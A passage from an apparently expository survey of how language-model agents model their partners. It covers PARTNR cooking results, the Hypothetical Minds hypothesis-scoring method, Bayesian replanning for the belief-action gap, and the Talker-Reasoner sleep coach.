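The last row shows that accurate information about the partner adds 23 points to the score in this game. The trained agent gained 12 of those points, while prompting gained fewer than two and lowered the score in one of the kitchens. A majority vote with no special attention to the partner did better than prompting, so the small gain from prompting may come from extra reasoning of any kind.

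Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that a prediction in words tends to commit the agent to one guess, whereas vectors can represent several possibilities at once. That would fit the PARTNR result, although we can't tell from the scores what the vectors contain. In other tests, the vectors helped the agent answer questions about its partner's beliefs, desires and next action, so they may amount to a level-1 model. The benefit also carried over to a partner the agent had not trained with, as the trained agent scored 17.3 points more on average than the untrained one when GPT-5.4 played the other cook.

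Prompting helped more in a negotiation game where each party had private preferences. Untrained agents reached an acceptable deal in 62% of games, prompted agents in 68% and trained agents in 71%.

### Checking predictions before relying on them

An agent can also keep its partner model in words and test it. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent on GPT-4 that writes several hypotheses about another player's strategy, such as "always plays rock". It uses each hypothesis to predict the player's next move. The hypothesis then earns a reward r of 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong, and the program updates its value V:

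V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

The agent treats a hypothesis as validated when its value passes 0.7. If the value starts at zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row, which raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. One wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23, and the hypothesis is no longer validated. When no hypothesis is validated, the agent still plans from its newest one.

Cross and colleagues compared this agent with PlanReAct, which had the same parts except for the module that writes and tests hypotheses. The games come from Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent tests in which players move around a map. The figures are average rewards over five episodes:

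| Other player | PlanReAct | Hypothetical Minds |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors: always paper | 13.0 | 59.6 |
| Rock-paper-scissors: counters the agent's last move | 21.1 | 23.2 |
| Cooking: skilled partner | 402.9 | 628.3 |
| Cooking: unhelpful partner | 292.6 | 426.8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: always cooperates | 78.8 | 78.7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: always defects | 22.5 | 21.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat | 42.2 | 52.5 |

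In the prisoner's dilemma, the hypotheses helped against tit-for-tat, which responds to what the agent does, but made no difference against players who never changed. In the cooking game, Hypothetical Minds had its clearest advantage with a skilled partner. With an unhelpful partner, Reflexion, a language agent without the module, scored 398.1, close to the 426.8 for Hypothetical Minds.

Testing the hypotheses was important to the method. In rock-paper-scissors, a version that wrote hypotheses but never scored them did worse than versions that scored them. GPT-4 sometimes found the right hypothesis by reasoning alone, but not reliably. The PARTNR planners had no comparable check on their predictions.

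The largest gains don't show that modelling a mind was necessary. "Always plays paper" describes behaviour, and a level-0 agent that tallied past moves could exploit the same pattern. An agent can also do well without working out its opponent. OPRE, a reinforcement learning method, scored highest overall in the prisoner's dilemma, and Cross and colleagues attribute this partly to how efficiently it collected resources on the map. Their own agent cost about $10 at the time for a 1,000-step game of rock-paper-scissors, compared with $4 for PlanReAct.

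#### Acting on a changed belief

A correct belief about the partner doesn't help if the agent keeps following its old plan. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, call this problem the *belief-action gap*. In their system, a program outside the language model stores a probability for each skill the partner might be using and updates it by Bayes' rule based on the partner's actions.

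Suppose the robot is washing up because it is 90% sure that its housemate is clearing the table. She walks to the sink and picks up a sponge. Say that each of these actions has a probability of 0.1 if she is clearing and 0.7 if she is washing up. The probability that she is still clearing is now

(0.9 × 0.1²) / (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.7²) ≈ 0.16

Before making this update, the program checks how likely her actions were under its previous best guess. Here this probability is 0.1², or 1%. If it is below a set threshold and the robot was confident in its guess, the program interrupts the robot and asks the language model for a new plan.

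Goel and colleagues tested adding a partner model in Overcooked and a similar game, with partners the agent had not met before. The partner model narrowed the belief-action gap. Simpler rules, such as replanning at regular intervals, could reach a similar score, but only by replanning more than 100 times per episode, roughly a hundred times as often as the agent with the partner model. In those cases, the partner model mostly saved computation.

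### Keeping beliefs about a user

A coach has to know what a person wants before it can plan for them. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes Talker-Reasoner, an agent built as a sleep coach. A fast language model, the Talker, holds the conversation. A slower one, the Reasoner, makes plans, looks up resources and keeps a structured record of the user's main concern, goals, habits and barriers to sleep. Both read from and write to a shared memory. The record is a level-1 model because it attributes goals to the user. It is a shallow one because it doesn't cover what the user thinks the coach believes or predict what the user will do.

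The Talker normally replies from the latest record in memory, which may be out of date. In one conversation, a user asked for a plan to deal with noise and light in the bedroom. The record still placed the user in an early stage of coaching, so the Talker improvised a generic list without waiting for the Reasoner. The user then asked for a more gradual plan with resources. By then the record included the user's concern and marked the conversation as in the planning stage, so the Talker waited for the Reasoner's plan.

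Christakopoulou and colleagues present example conversations but don't compare their coach with one that keeps no separate record of the user. A language model can also read a user's goals directly from the conversation, so the examples don't show how much the record adds. The record might matter more over several weeks, when the conversation has become too long to reread in full.

### When a partner model is worth its cost

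A partner model helps only when it changes what the agent does, and when those changes are right often enough to outweigh the mistakes. It is hard to gain much from one in PARTNR, because both agents have read the same task and an agent can often see what its partner is doing. If the robot can see the housemate carrying the plate, it has little need to predict that she will.

A partner model can help more when the partner's intentions are hidden. At the dinner table, the robot can see the fork in the woman's hand but not her wish to finish the meal. It can often ask her, which may be easier and more reliable than inferring the answer. Inference is more useful when a question would come too late or interrupt too often.

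**Conflicting goals** make asking less reliable, because an opponent may have a reason to lie and its visible actions may be feints. Prompting may have helped in the negotiation game because the players' preferences were private. But Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out a risk in using a partner model here. An agent with a fixed depth of reasoning can fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent, which could then exploit the agent's expectations.

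False beliefs are hard to detect by watching a partner. If a robot moves a cup while its housemate is out, her behaviour won't reveal her mistake until she looks in the wrong place. A level-0 robot could report every object it moves, but most of those messages would be useless to her. A robot that tracked her beliefs could tell her only about the cup. The PARTNR comparison didn't test this, because it scored agents on predicting actions.

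Repeated contact with a partner gives an agent time to make up for poor early results. In rock-paper-scissors, Hypothetical Minds scored about zero or lost points while it was gathering information, then did well once it had confirmed a hypothesis. A household robot would reach that stage, but a delivery robot would not if it passes each stranger only once.

Simpler models also improve with repetition. Weis and colleagues trained agents that learned to exploit an opponent within a game, with no component for modelling its mind. A tally may be enough for stable habits, but it does badly when behaviour changes for a reason it doesn't record. For example, when the housemate's new job cut the rate at which she cleared away cups from 30% to 5%, a tally of 100 ten-minute periods before the change and 100 after it would give an estimate of 17.5%. A robot whose model of her included the new job and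 her hurry to leave could lower its estimate on the first morning.
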